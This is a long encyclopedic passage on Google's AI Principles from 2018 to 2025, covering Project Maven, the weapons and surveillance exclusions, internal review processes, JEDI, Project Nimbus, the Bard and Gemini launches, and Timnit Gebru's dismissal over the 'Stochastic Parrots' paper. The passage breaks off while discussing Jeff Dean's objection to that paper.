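# Google's AI Principles and its responsible AI practice, from 2018 to the 2025 revision

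## Project Maven and the AI Principles of June 2018

Google's AI Principles are the company's published statement of how it will develop and use artificial intelligence. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, issued the first version on 7 June 2018 in a blog post that consisted mainly of seven objectives for AI and a list of four kinds of application that Google would not pursue. The company rewrote the principles on 4 February 2025 and dropped the list. The 2018 version resulted from a dispute over a military contract, and much of its wording makes sense only in light of that dispute.

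Companies publish such documents partly for their own engineers and partly for outsiders. *Google Is the Latest to Recognize Value of Adopting Ethical Standards* (2018), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, argued that written norms give developers and executives a standard to check systems against. These norms also signal to policymakers and courts that the company has already decided which uses it permits, which may limit or block new regulation. Google also had a more immediate reason, because thousands of its staff had asked for a policy.

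Companies and governments use the term "responsible AI" for managing harms of AI such as bias, privacy loss, unsafe products and misuse. At Google, this work included reviewing proposed deals and training staff on unfair bias in machine learning. More than 10,000 employees had taken this training by the time Google published its *AI Principles 1-Year Progress Update* (2019).

### The Maven contract

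Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, founded Project Maven in April 2017, when American drones were recording more video than analysts could watch. *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) describes a case in which five people stared at drone feeds all day and still missed a lot. Work's founding memo, *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (Department of Defense, 2017), first tasked the team with fielding computer vision (software that recognises things in images) for the campaign against Islamic State. The software was to detect and classify objects in drone video and alert an analyst. Colonel Drew Cukor, who ran the project, wanted it to cover 38 classes of object at first and hoped that one analyst would eventually do two or three times as much work (Department of Defense, *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms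 to War Zone by Year’s End*).

Google quietly joined Project Maven in September 2017. It worked through ECS Federal, a Virginia company that held the Pentagon contract, on terms that barred press releases without mutual consent. Those terms come from internal emails in The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018), which also describes an internal work timeline. In October, a Google Cloud team visited Beale Air Force Base to meet the Air Force analysts who would use the software and were due to start testing it in June 2018. Google's engineers kept working with the military to adjust the product, including its user interface. In the emails, Fei-Fei Li, head scientist at Google Cloud, warned colleagues that the deal was "red meat to the media".

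Many employees first heard of the work in late February 2018. The public learned of it in early March from Conger and Cameron's *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones*, published on the news site Gizmodo. A Google spokesperson told Gizmodo that the company was supplying programming interfaces for TensorFlow, its open-source machine-learning library, to help recognise objects in unclassified footage. The spokesperson said the technology flagged images for human review and was "for non-offensive uses only".

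Staff answered with a letter to Pichai, which Global News published in full in *Google employees ask tech giant to pull out of Pentagon AI project*. Diane Greene, who ran Google Cloud, had assured them that the technology would not fly drones or launch weapons. The signatories replied that this ruled out only "a narrow set of direct applications", and that the military could easily use the technology to help with those tasks once it had it. They asked Google to cancel the project and to "draft, publicize and enforce" a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology.

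*Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project* (Shane and Wakabayashi, 2018) reported in early April that the letter had more than 3,100 signatures. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *'The business of war'*, a company spokesman responded that most people had signed before Google had a chance to explain itself. By May, the letter had nearly 4,000 signatures. More than 700 academics signed a separate letter, and Entrepreneur quoted academics warning that the military would be "just a short step away" from letting drones kill without human supervision.

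About a dozen employees resigned in May. In Gizmodo's *Google Employees Resign in Protest Against Pentagon Contract* (2018), some argued that people, not algorithms, should do potentially lethal work, while others objected more to executives becoming less open about contested business decisions. Google had promised its staff an update on its ethics policy within a few weeks, but the policy had still not appeared. One employee told the site that the concerns "should have been addressed before we entered this contract". Greene later wrote in a Google post that the company had seen the need for principles when it first considered the deal, but Google did not publish them until nine months after signing.

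Conflicting figures for the contract's value made the dispute worse. Greene had told a staff meeting that the contract was "only" for $9 million. In the leaked emails of September 2017, Aileen Black of Google's defence sales team put the total at $25–30 million, of which Google would receive $15 million over 18 months. She wrote that spending was budgeted at $250 million a year as the programme grew. The Intercept read this as revenue that Google expected, but Black's sentence is about spending on the programme and leaves Google's share open. The gap between Greene's $9 million and Black's $15 million is harder to explain. Greene may have meant an annual or initial figure, since $15 million over 18 months is $10 million a year, but Google declined to discuss the emails. Black also saw benefits beyond the fee. She called Maven "directly related" to the Pentagon's move to cloud computing, apparently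 meaning JEDI, a $10 billion contract for which Google later decided not to bid, and described the fast-tracking of Google's security certification as "priceless".

On 1 June 2018 Greene told Google Cloud staff that the company would not renew its Project Maven contract. She said the backlash had been bad for Google and that the company had pursued the contract when it was actively seeking military work, according to Engadget's *Google reportedly won't renew its controversial military AI contract* (2018). Staff had asked Google to cancel the contract. The Intercept (2018) reported that work would instead continue until the 18-month contract ended in March 2019, and that Google had not promised to forgo other military AI contracts.

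In 2019 Kent Walker, Google's senior vice president for global affairs, emailed staff that another technology company, which he did not name, would take over the Project Maven work when Google's contract expired. Walker wrote that the company would run some of the workloads on "off-the-shelf Google Cloud Platform", meaning basic computing "rather than Cloud AI or other Cloud Services". He added that Google had arranged the transition with the Defense Department in a way consistent with the AI Principles, and that Google's internal ethics review had approved the new vendor. The Intercept, which obtained the email, noted that Walker did not say how Google would be paid or which workloads he meant.

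The military also kept using Google's models after the company withdrew from Maven in 2019. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book on Maven, recounts that Google's algorithms supported operations in Afghanistan until the contract ended. The Maven team then continued to use them, with a different company maintaining them, until Apple bought that company in early 2020 and stopped the work.

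### The text of 7 June 2018

Pichai introduced the Principles as "concrete standards that will actively govern our research and product development". Under the seven objectives, AI should be socially beneficial, avoid creating or reinforcing unfair bias, be built and tested for safety, be accountable to people, incorporate privacy design principles, uphold high standards of scientific excellence, and be available for uses that accord with the Principles. The objectives are mostly worded more softly than Pichai's introduction. Google would "strive" for accurate information, "seek to avoid" unjust impacts and "aspire" to scientific excellence. Where it promised something outright, it often qualified the promise with the word "appropriate", as in "appropriate human direction and control".

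The first objective contains the benefit-risk test, the rule on which most decisions depend. Google will weigh a broad range of social and economic factors and proceed where it believes that "the overall likely benefits substantially exceed the foreseeable risks and downsides". The test gives no method for comparing a benefit to one group with a risk to another, and it sets no threshold for "substantially". It also depends on what Google believes, so an outsider who weighed the same facts differently would not have shown that Google broke the rule, only that they disagreed with its judgment.

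The seventh objective lists four factors for judging dual-use technology, meaning technology with more than one use. The first is the technology's primary purpose and likely use, including how easily someone could adapt it to a harmful one. The others are whether the technology is unique or generally available, whether its use will have significant impact, and whether Google is "providing general-purpose tools, integrating tools for customers, or developing custom solutions". Google did not weight or rank the factors.

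The list that follows, headed "AI applications we will not pursue", commits Google not to "design or deploy" AI in four areas. This wording arguably still allows Google to sell computing power to another firm that designs and deploys the AI, as in the 2019 handover.

The first exclusion covers technologies that do "overall harm" or probably will. When a technology carries a "material" risk, Google will proceed only if it believes that the benefits substantially outweigh the risks, and will apply suitable safety constraints. This repeats the first objective's benefit-risk test and adds only the safety constraints, so the other three exclusions are the only ones that can stop a project regardless of its benefits.

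The second is the weapons exclusion, which covers weapons "or other technologies" whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or to "directly facilitate" injury. Purpose is what the maker intends and implementation is how the technology works in use, so either can trigger the ban. The word "principal" permits technologies for which injury is a secondary use, and "directly" permits contributions several steps removed from the harm. The grammar is ambiguous about whether the "principal purpose" condition applies only to "other technologies", in which case Google ruled out all weapons, or also to weapons, in which case a weapon aimed mainly at equipment might be allowed. Pichai's explanation, "we are not developing AI for use in weapons", supports the first reading, and Greene went further in a post the same day, promising not to support AI for "weaponized systems".

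The third exclusion covers "technologies that gather or use information for surveillance violating internationally accepted norms". Google may still build surveillance technology that does not violate these norms, but the text does not name them. The fourth covers "technologies whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights". It mentions purpose but not "implementation". If Google built a tool for a lawful purpose and a customer used it unlawfully, the tool would breach the fourth exclusion only if one inferred its purpose from that use.

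Pichai ended the list by naming the work with governments and the military that Google would continue: cybersecurity, training, military recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. He said Google would "actively look for more ways" to help. Google's *AI Principles*, a later PDF of the same text, omits that paragraph and adds under the exclusions that "this list may evolve".

### Applying the weapons exclusion to Maven

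Maven is the obvious test of the second exclusion, but whether the exclusion covered it is less clear than either side suggested in 2018. The system labeled objects such as vehicles and people in drone video. An analyst reviewed the labels, another person decided whether to act on them, and a third fired any weapon.

Maven passes on that description. Its purpose in Work's memo was to reduce the work of analysing video and "increase actionable intelligence". Cukor said in 2017 that AI would not be selecting targets in combat "any time soon", and Greene maintained that saving lives was the "overarching intent". Several human decisions came between a label and an injury, so the label did not directly facilitate the injury. The early software was also too inaccurate to act on without checking. Kraus, drawing on Manson, notes that more than half of its detections were wrong.

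The case that Project Maven fails the test rests on how the footage was used. It served a bombing campaign, and The Intercept said the work was meant to help drone analysts "better target bombing strikes". Cukor spoke of increasing "the ability of weapon systems to detect objects". If an air force uses a labelled vehicle mainly to decide whether to strike it, then the technology's principal implementation can fairly be described as injury, and the remaining question is how direct the link is. According to Bateman and Manson, Cukor wanted a digital map on which a user could click a white dot, take its coordinates and target against it, and Google was meant to build the map. Such a design makes the link more direct by removing steps from the targeting process.

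The answer therefore also depends on when the test is applied. In 2020, after Google had left, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps began testing how Maven's later software could assist targeting, and one officer described approving its conclusions in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." Object detection that passes the exclusion in 2017 could fail it a few years later, even if the software still recognises the same things. Google's text has no rule about when to apply the test or whether to repeat it.

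The factor on Google's involvement weighs towards refusal in the same case. If Google was supplying only TensorFlow, it was providing a general-purpose tool that anyone, including the military, could download and use without its help. Staff called Maven "customized", and the evidence supports them. Google's engineers met the end users and reworked the interface for them. Emails behind Quartz's *Google reportedly pitched the US Pentagon a Google Earth-like AI surveillance tool* describe a system for watching vehicles, people and crowds across an entire city, in which a user could click on a building and see everything associated with it. Such a system is a custom product, unlike a free library, and is easy to adapt to a harmful use. Walker's 2019 distinction between basic computing and Cloud AI follows the same factor, this time to justify staying involved. But the four factors only guide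 Google's evaluation and do not change the wording of the exclusion, so a project can look bad on all of them and still fall outside it.

A Google representative told The Verge, for its article *Google pledges not to develop AI weapons*, that the company would probably not have joined Maven had the Principles existed. The work was "non-offensive", and so hypothetically allowed, but too close for comfort. Google's caution, rather than the text of the Principles, would therefore have kept it out of Maven, and the text left the company free to be less cautious with the next contract.

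### The criticism in 2018

Critics saw this at once. Kelleher (2018), in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*, pointed out that nobody could tell which weapons had injury as their "principal purpose", or which norms were internationally accepted when the United States was rewriting many of them. Peter Asaro, a professor at The New School who had helped write an open letter against the contract, argued in Gizmodo's *Google Backtracks, Says Its AI Will Not Be Used for Weapons* that states dispute the norms on espionage, mass surveillance and even drone surveillance, so Maven itself might or might not have broken the third exclusion, depending on who read it. One Google employee told Gizmodo that the Principles were "a hollow PR statement", while another thought they were a good start.

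*How Good Are Google's New AI Ethics Principles* (2018), from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, was friendlier than most responses. It called the document well thought-out on many fronts and recommended that other companies consider something similar. But it objected to the larger gap, that Google had not committed to independent and transparent review, which left the public to rely on "internal, secret processes". BloombergQuint's column *What Google's AI Principles Left Out* (2018) also took up the proposal for independent review and asked who would decide whether Google had kept its commitments. Under the June 2018 text, that could only be Google, because Pichai named no reviewing body, set out no procedure, and did not commit to publishing decisions or letting anyone outside the company contest them.

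So "concrete standards" fairly described part of the document. A contract to build a missile's guidance system would have broken the second exclusion on any sensible reading, and anyone who learned of it could have said so. For work less directly connected to weapons, such as Maven, how strictly the standards applied depended on the people applying them. The staff had asked Google to draft, publicize and enforce a policy, and the published text met the first two requests but not the third.

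So far, enforcement had come from the staff. Asaro warned that without more public transparency, everyone would keep relying on "conscientious employees" willing to risk their positions. Those employees had learned about Maven and argued about it on internal channels. Laura Nolan, who resigned over the project, later told Fortune that Google responded to the affair by cracking down on internal communication, closing many of the mailing lists and shutting the internal social network (Beatrice Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*).

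## How Google applied the Principles to contracts and products

The June 2018 text named no reviewing body, but Google set up the Responsible Innovation team at the same time to check proposed products, research and deals against the Principles. The team began with about half a dozen full-time employees, according to Google's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021). Google described the team's work in a December 2018 post and then in yearly progress reports. Most of what outsiders know about the process comes from Google's own reports.

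### How a review worked

Any employee could request a review of a product, research paper, partnership or other idea, according to Google's *AI Principles 2020 Progress update* (2020). The review team also searched the pipeline of research projects and customer deals for riskier ones.

The reviewers worked out which Principles applied and searched their library of past decisions for precedents. They estimated the scale, severity and likelihood of the best and worst outcomes, and consulted specialists where necessary. They then agreed on changes with the product team, and the changes became part of the development plan once company leaders approved them. The central team settled most cases, but a council of senior executives, later called the Advanced Technology Review Council, handled especially difficult ones and those that could affect several products. The council could order significant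 changes or stop a project.

In 2022 the team adopted a more formal measure of risk. Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022) defines it as the magnitude of a harm multiplied by its likelihood and frequency, so a rare disaster and a common nuisance can score the same. Reviewers first estimated the risk without safeguards and then matched safeguards to it. They also counted the harm of not launching, such as patients going without a useful diagnostic tool. This made the benefit-risk test more methodical than it had been in 2018, although Google did not publish the level of risk at which it would refuse a project.

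A formula of this kind helps less with the exclusions on weapons, surveillance and breaches of international law, which apply regardless of benefits. For surveillance, the team piloted a separate framework covering the technology's purpose, its intended users and the safeguards that would apply. Google also settled on minimum norms, requiring surveillance to be legitimate, lawful, necessary and proportionate. This partly answered critics who had asked in 2018 which "internationally accepted norms" Google meant, but it came four years after the exclusion.

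Google Cloud, which sells to businesses and governments, had two review committees, one for products and one for early-stage deals for custom AI. Four senior executives sat on the deal committee and escalated any case on which they did not all agree. In 2019 the product committee rejected a tool for judging creditworthiness because it could disadvantage groups including women and racial minorities. The deal committee then turned down many custom credit projects, and Google Cloud eventually paused all such work. The Principles' exclusions did not cover credit scoring. Google gave up this business because of the objective on unfair bias, so the objectives could also stop a sale, although they were worded more softly than the exclusions.

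Google counted more than 100 reviews in the first six months. Its *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* (2023) reports more than 500 reviews in 2023, over twice as many as in 2022, and most of them concerned generative AI. In 2022, reviewers approved most projects on condition that teams applied their suggestions. Google did not say how many projects it had refused, and it chose which cases to describe, so outsiders cannot tell how often a review stopped something Google wanted to do.

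Google tried to bring in outside advisers. On 26 March 2019, *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Walker, 2019) named eight people who would meet four times that year to discuss questions such as facial recognition. Thousands of Google employees and others signed a petition to remove one of them, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, according to Axios' *Google ends controversial AI advisory board* (2019). Google dissolved the council on 4 April, before it had done any work, and said it would find other ways to get outside opinions. The council would only have given advice, so dissolving it did not change who made the decisions.

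### JEDI and facial recognition

On 8 October 2018 Google said it would not bid for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract that could have been worth $10 billion over ten years. In a statement printed in Fox Business' *Google pulls out of race for billion dollar Pentagon defense contract*, Google said it "couldn't be assured" that the contract would align with the Principles, and that parts of the work required government certifications it did not have. At the time Google had provisional certification to handle data at a "moderate" level of security, while Amazon and Microsoft had higher clearances, Firstpost reported. Google also said it would have bid for parts of JEDI if the Pentagon had allowed several suppliers, according to Android Central's *Google withdraws its bid for Pentagon's $10 billion cloud contract*.

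How much the Principles contributed to this decision is unclear. Google might well have lost anyway, given the missing certifications. Beatrice Nolan (2026) wrote in Fortune that the backlash over Maven had made the company wary of any defence work, which would have been a reason to withdraw regardless of the Principles. Yet Google did not avoid the Pentagon altogether. Aileen Black, the executive whose emails about Maven had leaked, said the company was "heavily pursuing" contracts that allowed several cloud suppliers (Edwards, 2018). Detrick (2018), in *Google Passes on a $10 Billion Pentagon Cloud Contract*, noted that some people asked why the Principles ruled out JEDI but not Dragonfly, a censored version of Google for China.

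The remark about several suppliers is consistent with an objection based on the Principles. A sole supplier would have had to host whatever the Pentagon put on its cloud, but as one of several, Google could have chosen which work to take. By Google's account, then, not knowing how a customer would use its technology was a reason to refuse.

The decision on facial recognition is better documented. In December 2018 Google said its cloud business would not offer a general-purpose facial recognition API, a service that other companies could build into their own software. Cloud's product reviewers had proposed this and the executive council had affirmed it, despite the revenue the API might have earned. Google said "some other companies" had chosen differently, according to Engadget's *Google pledges to hold off on selling facial recognition technology* (2018).

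The word "general-purpose" was important because a customer with such a service could search for any face, and Google would have little control over whose. Google later released a much narrower product that recognised celebrities in professionally made film and video. Google hired Business for Social Responsibility (BSR), a human rights consultancy, which warned that customers might use the tool for surveillance. Google adopted BSR's recommendations. It defined "celebrity" narrowly, sold only to customers it had vetted, let celebrities opt out and prevented customers from adding other faces.

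Google had only postponed the general product, however. It said it would first work through "important technology and policy questions". IAPP, the privacy professionals' association, noted that Walker did not specify the questions or say whether the police and the military would be barred from buying the technology. Google also used facial recognition in its own home device, the Nest Hub Max. The feature was off by default, and after setup the matching took place on the device.

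### Project Nimbus

In April 2021 Google and Amazon won Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to supply cloud computing to the Israeli government. Some months earlier, Google's lawyers, policy staff and outside consultants had assessed the deal for executives and warned that Google's services could be linked to human rights violations, including in the West Bank, according to a New York Times report carried by Deccan Herald.

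The Intercept's *Google Worried It Couldn’t Control How Israel Uses Project Nimbus, Files Reveal* (2025) showed why Google would struggle to prevent this. An internal report written before the bid predicted "very limited visibility" into how Israel used the software. Google could not restrict which services or information the government, including the Defense Ministry and the Israeli Security Agency (Shin Bet), moved to the cloud. Customers could use the services for anything legal under the laws that applied to them. A second report, written after Google won the contract, added that Israel could extend it for up to 23 years and that Google had "limited ability" to leave. If Google's terms conflicted with the government's requirements, the interpretation most favourable to the customer would prevail.

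The first report also said that Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, would personally approve the contract with full understanding and acceptance of the risks. This describes a planned approval and does not prove what Kurian read, but it makes it unlikely that the warnings stopped at a junior level. Google estimated that a data centre in Israel could bring in $3.3 billion between 2023 and 2027, including sales to private companies.

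The consultancy BSR also advised Google on the Nimbus contract, and recommended withholding machine learning and AI from the Israeli military. The Intercept reported in 2022 that Google made its full set of AI tools available to Israeli state customers, including the Defense Ministry. Google had followed BSR's advice on celebrity recognition, where it wrote the terms and could refuse any customer. It probably could not refuse customers under the Nimbus contract.

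Google has given much the same answer to questions about Nimbus for years. In a statement relayed by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, it said that Israeli ministries had agreed to its terms of service and acceptable use policy. It said the contract was not meant for secret or highly sensitive work, or for military work connected with weapons or intelligence. It also said it would not design or deploy AI as weapons or for mass surveillance.

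This reply is narrower than it sounds, because the internal reports expected unclassified work from both the Defense Ministry and Shin Bet. The protection offered by Google's terms is also in doubt. A lawyer from Israel's finance ministry told reporters that the tender prevented Google from ever cutting off service. Dawn's *Israel demanded Google, Amazon use secret code to bypass legal obligations* summarises a Guardian investigation that reached the same conclusion from Israeli government documents. The documents state that the companies are not allowed to restrict Israel's access, even if they find that it has violated their terms of service.

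Signing Nimbus probably did not breach any of the four exclusions, which limit what Google designs or deploys. A general-purpose cloud service is the kind of involvement that the Principles restrict least. Nimbus is harder to reconcile with the seventh objective, in which Google promised to "work to limit potentially harmful or abusive applications". A supplier has few ways to keep that promise if it cannot see how a customer uses its technology, restrict that use or leave. The contract also fits badly with Google's reason for declining JEDI in 2018, which was that it could not be sure how its technology would be used. Google signed Nimbus in 2021 after its own staff had explained that it could not control the uses.

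Microsoft, which also sells cloud services to Israel, had more freedom to act than Google. In September 2025, after an inquiry into mass surveillance of Palestinians, it cited its terms of service and cut off a unit of Israel's Defense Ministry from some services. The Washington Post's *Google helped Israeli military contractor with AI, whistleblower alleges* (2026) makes this comparison, but is mainly about a separate accusation against Google.

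A former Google employee filed a complaint with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, in August 2025. According to documents in the complaint, someone with an Israel Defense Forces email address asked Google Cloud in July 2024 for help making Gemini, Google's AI model, more reliable at identifying drones, armoured vehicles and soldiers in aerial video. The person's name matched that of an employee of CloudEx, an Israeli company described in the complaint as a military contractor. Google's staff made suggestions and ran internal tests, and the customer later said the problem had resolved itself. The former employee argues that this support broke the Principles' exclusions on weapons and surveillance, and that Google had therefore misled its investors.

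Google denied breaking the Principles. It said it had answered a general question as it would for any customer, and that the account spent less than "a couple hundred dollars" a month on AI, too little for any meaningful use. The exclusions make no exception for small accounts. The Post noted that Google's video analysis service costs 15 cents a minute after the first 1,000 minutes. At that price, $200 would cover the analysis of about 22 more hours of footage a month, although Gemini may be priced differently.

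But the complaint does not establish a breach. It links the request to operations in Gaza without specific evidence, and, as with Maven, it is unsettled how directly software that identifies soldiers in a video contributes to an injury. The more certain problem is that Google designed its reviews for products, research and deals, while this request arrived as a support ticket. The former employee called the ethics review "robust" for other projects and said Google had a double standard on Israel and Gaza.

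### Language models, Bard and Gemini

For several years the review process slowed Google's work on generative AI. In 2021 the executive council allowed research on large language models to continue "cautiously" but ruled that Google should not launch one without a full review. LaMDA, a conversational model, had gone through eleven reviews by the end of 2022. Google also held back Imagen, which makes pictures from written descriptions, after internal tests found that it favoured lighter skin and Western gender stereotypes.

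The pressure to launch grew after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Google opened Bard, a chatbot first built on LaMDA, to the public in March 2023. In April, The New York Times reported that two reviewers had recommended against the launch because they thought Bard made inaccurate and dangerous statements. Jen Gennai, who led the Responsible Innovation team, reportedly removed that recommendation from their risk assessment and played down the risks. Bloomberg also reported that Gennai had overruled the reviewers. Gennai replied that it was not the reviewers' place to say whether Bard should go ahead, because it was an experiment, and that she had corrected mistaken assumptions in the assessment and added more risks to it.

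Google's published process gives Gennai's reply some support, because it left the hardest decisions to senior executives. But those executives depended on the assessment they received, and if the press accounts are right, it no longer included the reviewers' view that the launch should be stopped. Google's 2023 progress report covers other precautions, such as adversarial testing and limits on Bard's claims to be human.

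In February 2024 Google suspended the generation of images of people in Gemini, the chatbot formerly called Bard, after it produced historical images with obvious errors, such as Nazi-era German soldiers as people of colour. Google explained that it had tuned the system to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where a range made no sense. The tests on Imagen had found the opposite bias two years earlier, so Google had recognised the risk and then overcorrected.

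### The system since 2024

The Responsible Innovation team no longer existed in its old form by the time of the Gemini errors. Google had moved it into its compliance office in 2022, and in 2023 began making AI reviews part of its general risk management. In January 2024 Wired reported that Google was splitting the team up, that Gennai had left her role and that most of the staff were moving to Trust and Safety, which deals with abuse of Google's products. Google said the change would strengthen the work and extend it across the company. That is plausible for a company adding AI to almost everything it sells, but the change also left no single team responsible for the Principles.

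Google's *Progress Report* (February 2026) describes the system that replaced it. A Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, approves model releases. Products built on those models go through their own expert risk reviews and launch forums. The AGI Futures Council, whose members come from Google's senior management and Alphabet's board, considers the long-term effects of artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most tasks). It makes recommendations and, unlike the earlier executive council, does not appear to decide individual cases.

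Google assesses the most severe risks under its Frontier Safety Framework. The framework sets "Critical Capability Levels", thresholds at which a model could cause severe harm if Google took no precautions. They cover cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation of users, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google tested Gemini 3 against these thresholds before its release, and published a report on why it considered the model safe to deploy. It also gave the UK AI Security Institute early access and obtained assessments from independent evaluators, including Apollo Research.

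Outsiders can therefore check more about Google's models than they could in 2018. They can read the safety reports, compare them with other evaluators' findings and test the released models themselves. But the framework measures what a model can do, and a contract to label vehicles in drone footage might not come near any of its thresholds. Google's description of its governance forums covers launches but does not mention the Cloud committee that reviewed custom deals, though that committee may still exist.

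Outsiders still depend largely on leaks to learn about Google's contracts, which is how the internal warnings about Nimbus became public. In 2025 shareholders proposed an independent audit of how Google determines whether customers' use of its technology for military, surveillance or censorship purposes contributes to human rights harms in conflict zones. The Intercept reported that Alphabet's board recommended voting against the proposal and cited the AI Principles as one reason no further oversight was necessary.

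## The dismissals of Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell and the research organization that followed

Google also reviewed what its researchers published about AI. A dispute over one paper in late 2020 led to the departures of both leaders of its Ethical AI team.

### The Ethical AI team and the approval of papers

Margaret Mitchell formed the team in late 2017 within Google Brain, one of the company's AI laboratories. Timnit Gebru joined as co-leader in September 2018. She had co-written a study that found commercial software for detecting gender in photographs to be nearly perfect for white men and highly inaccurate for Black women. She had also signed the researchers' letter against Project Maven.

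In *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*, Simonite (2021) describes Mitchell and Gebru's group as about a dozen people whose main job was research. Google's other responsible AI teams were closer to its business priorities. Their group included sociologists and anthropologists, and some members asked whether companies should build certain kinds of AI at all. In January 2019 Mitchell, Gebru and seven collaborators introduced Model Cards, short documents that set out where a model works well and where it is likely to fail. Google Cloud adopted them. The team also got Gmail to stop suggesting gendered pronouns in automatic replies and helped shape the restricted celebrity-recognition service.

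The team mostly worked by persuasion. Mitchell sometimes wrote code for product teams herself because they had no engineers to spare for safeguards.

Its own papers, however, needed Google's permission. Google reviewed every paper that an employee wanted to publish outside the company for problems such as the disclosure of trade secrets. In 2020 it added a second check for "sensitive topics". Researchers had to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before starting work on subjects such as face analysis or categories of race, gender and political affiliation, according to Reuters' *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research* (2020). In at least three cases, Google asked authors not to cast its technology in a negative light. The reporters, Dave and Dastin, could not date the page describing the policy, but three employees told them it began in June.

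Reuters' *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020), a longer version of the story, lists more of these subjects, including the oil industry, China, Israel, religion and any study of bias in Google's own services. It also quotes a senior manager who told researchers to "take great care to strike a positive tone" in a paper on content recommendation. The manager added that this did not mean hiding from "the real challenges".

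The Responsible Innovation team reviewed products for harm to users and the public, whereas legal and public relations staff reviewing a paper had to consider risks to the company. That is normal for a company, but it fits awkwardly with the Principles' objective on scientific excellence, which professed a commitment to open inquiry.

### The argument of "Stochastic Parrots"

In September 2020, about 40 Google employees met to discuss the future of large language models, which learn to predict text from very large collections of writing. Two responsible AI teams attended, but Gebru's was not invited. That month Gebru contacted Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and they agreed to write a paper on the risks of such models. The paper reported no new experiments.

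Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) began *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* with energy use. They compared the roughly 5 tonnes of carbon dioxide an average person causes in a year with an estimated 284 tonnes for developing one language model. They argued that the people harmed were not the ones who benefited. Residents of the Maldives, which may be largely under water by 2100, would suffer from the emissions of English-language models, while nobody was building models of similar size for their own language, Dhivehi. They wanted researchers to report energy use and treat efficiency as a measure of quality.

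The second argument was that a huge collection of web text does not represent everyone. OpenAI's GPT-2 learned from pages linked on Reddit, where 67% of American users were men and 64% were aged 18 to 29. Filtering can make the imbalance worse. One widely used collection excluded every page containing any of about 400 "bad" words, most of them related to sex, and so lost pages written by gay and transgender people about their own lives. Bender and colleagues proposed budgeting for documentation at the start and collecting only as much text as that budget could cover. This limit would have ruled out most of the large models of the time.

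Their third argument, which gave the paper its name, was that a language model stitches together sequences of words according to probability, "without any reference to meaning", as a parrot might. People nonetheless read fluent text as if someone meant it. As an example of the harm, the paper cited a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after translation software turned his "good morning" into "attack them".

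The claim that these systems understood nothing rested partly on a theoretical argument and partly on tests of models such as BERT, which Google released in 2018. The models did badly once researchers removed superficial clues from the test questions. These results are weak evidence about the far more capable models that came later. But the warning about readers does not depend on them, because people can trust fluent, false text whether or not the system that produced it understands anything.

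### The order to retract and the end of Gebru's employment

Several senior people knew about the paper in advance. Gebru described it to Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, who replied that he "would definitely learn from reading it". Marian Croak, an engineering executive on the council that decided difficult AI Principles cases, asked for a copy.

About a week before Thanksgiving, Megan Kacholia, an executive in Google Research, told Gebru to retract the paper or remove the Google authors' names by 27 November. Kacholia then gave a list of the paper's faults to Gebru's manager, Samy Bengio, but told him to read it aloud and not to send it. By Gebru's account and notes from the time, the list included no specific edits, and the faults listed included treating some topics "casually" and painting too bleak a picture. Gebru sent back a six-page response asking how to revise the paper.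 On Monday 30 November, Kacholia asked for confirmation that the authors would withdraw it or remove Google's name.

Gebru sent two emails the next day. In the first, to Kacholia, she offered to take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more transparent process for later papers. Otherwise, she wrote, she would leave after taking time to prepare her team.

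The second email went to an internal mailing list for women at Google Brain and their allies. Platformer published it in full in *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*. Gebru told colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity because "it doesn't make a difference", since leaders faced no consequences for failing to hire women. She described the retraction order as "silencing marginalized voices" and suggested seeking pressure from outside the company, such as from Congress.

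On 2 December Kacholia rejected the offer and ended Gebru's employment at once. "The end of your employment should happen faster than your email reflects," she wrote, adding that parts of the message to the mailing list were "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager". Gebru tweeted that Google had fired her. Dean told staff the next day that Google had accepted her resignation.

Dean's and Gebru's accounts agree on most of the facts. Dean wrote that Gebru had set conditions for staying, including the names of everyone consulted in the review, and had said she would otherwise leave and "work on an end date". Gebru also describes a conditional offer to leave at a later date. They disagree about whether Google accepted her resignation or fired her. Google could fairly treat her email as notice that she would leave if it refused her conditions. But she had not proposed leaving that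 day, and Kacholia justified the earlier date by Gebru's conduct on the mailing list, which is a reason to dismiss someone, not to accept a resignation. Google therefore decided to end her employment immediately, and "fired" describes that better than "resigned".

Dean and Gebru also disagree about procedure. Dean wrote that Gebru and her co-authors had shared the paper a day before the conference deadline, when Google required two weeks, and that someone had approved it for submission without waiting for the reviewers. Gebru wrote that she had sent it to more than 30 researchers and had told the policy and public relations staff about it before she began writing. Members of her team replied that Google applied the two-week rule unevenly, according to The Verge's *Google reportedly asked employees to ‘strike a positive tone’ in research paper* (2020). Gebru and her co-authors could have revised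 the paper until the end of January 2021, so Google did not have to choose between publishing it unchanged and withdrawing it, even if they submitted it late.

### Dean's objection and the energy estimate

Dean's stated reason was that the paper "ignored too much relevant research". He wrote that it discussed the environmental impact of large models but disregarded later work showing much greater efficiency, and that it raised concerns about bias without considering recent work on reducing it.

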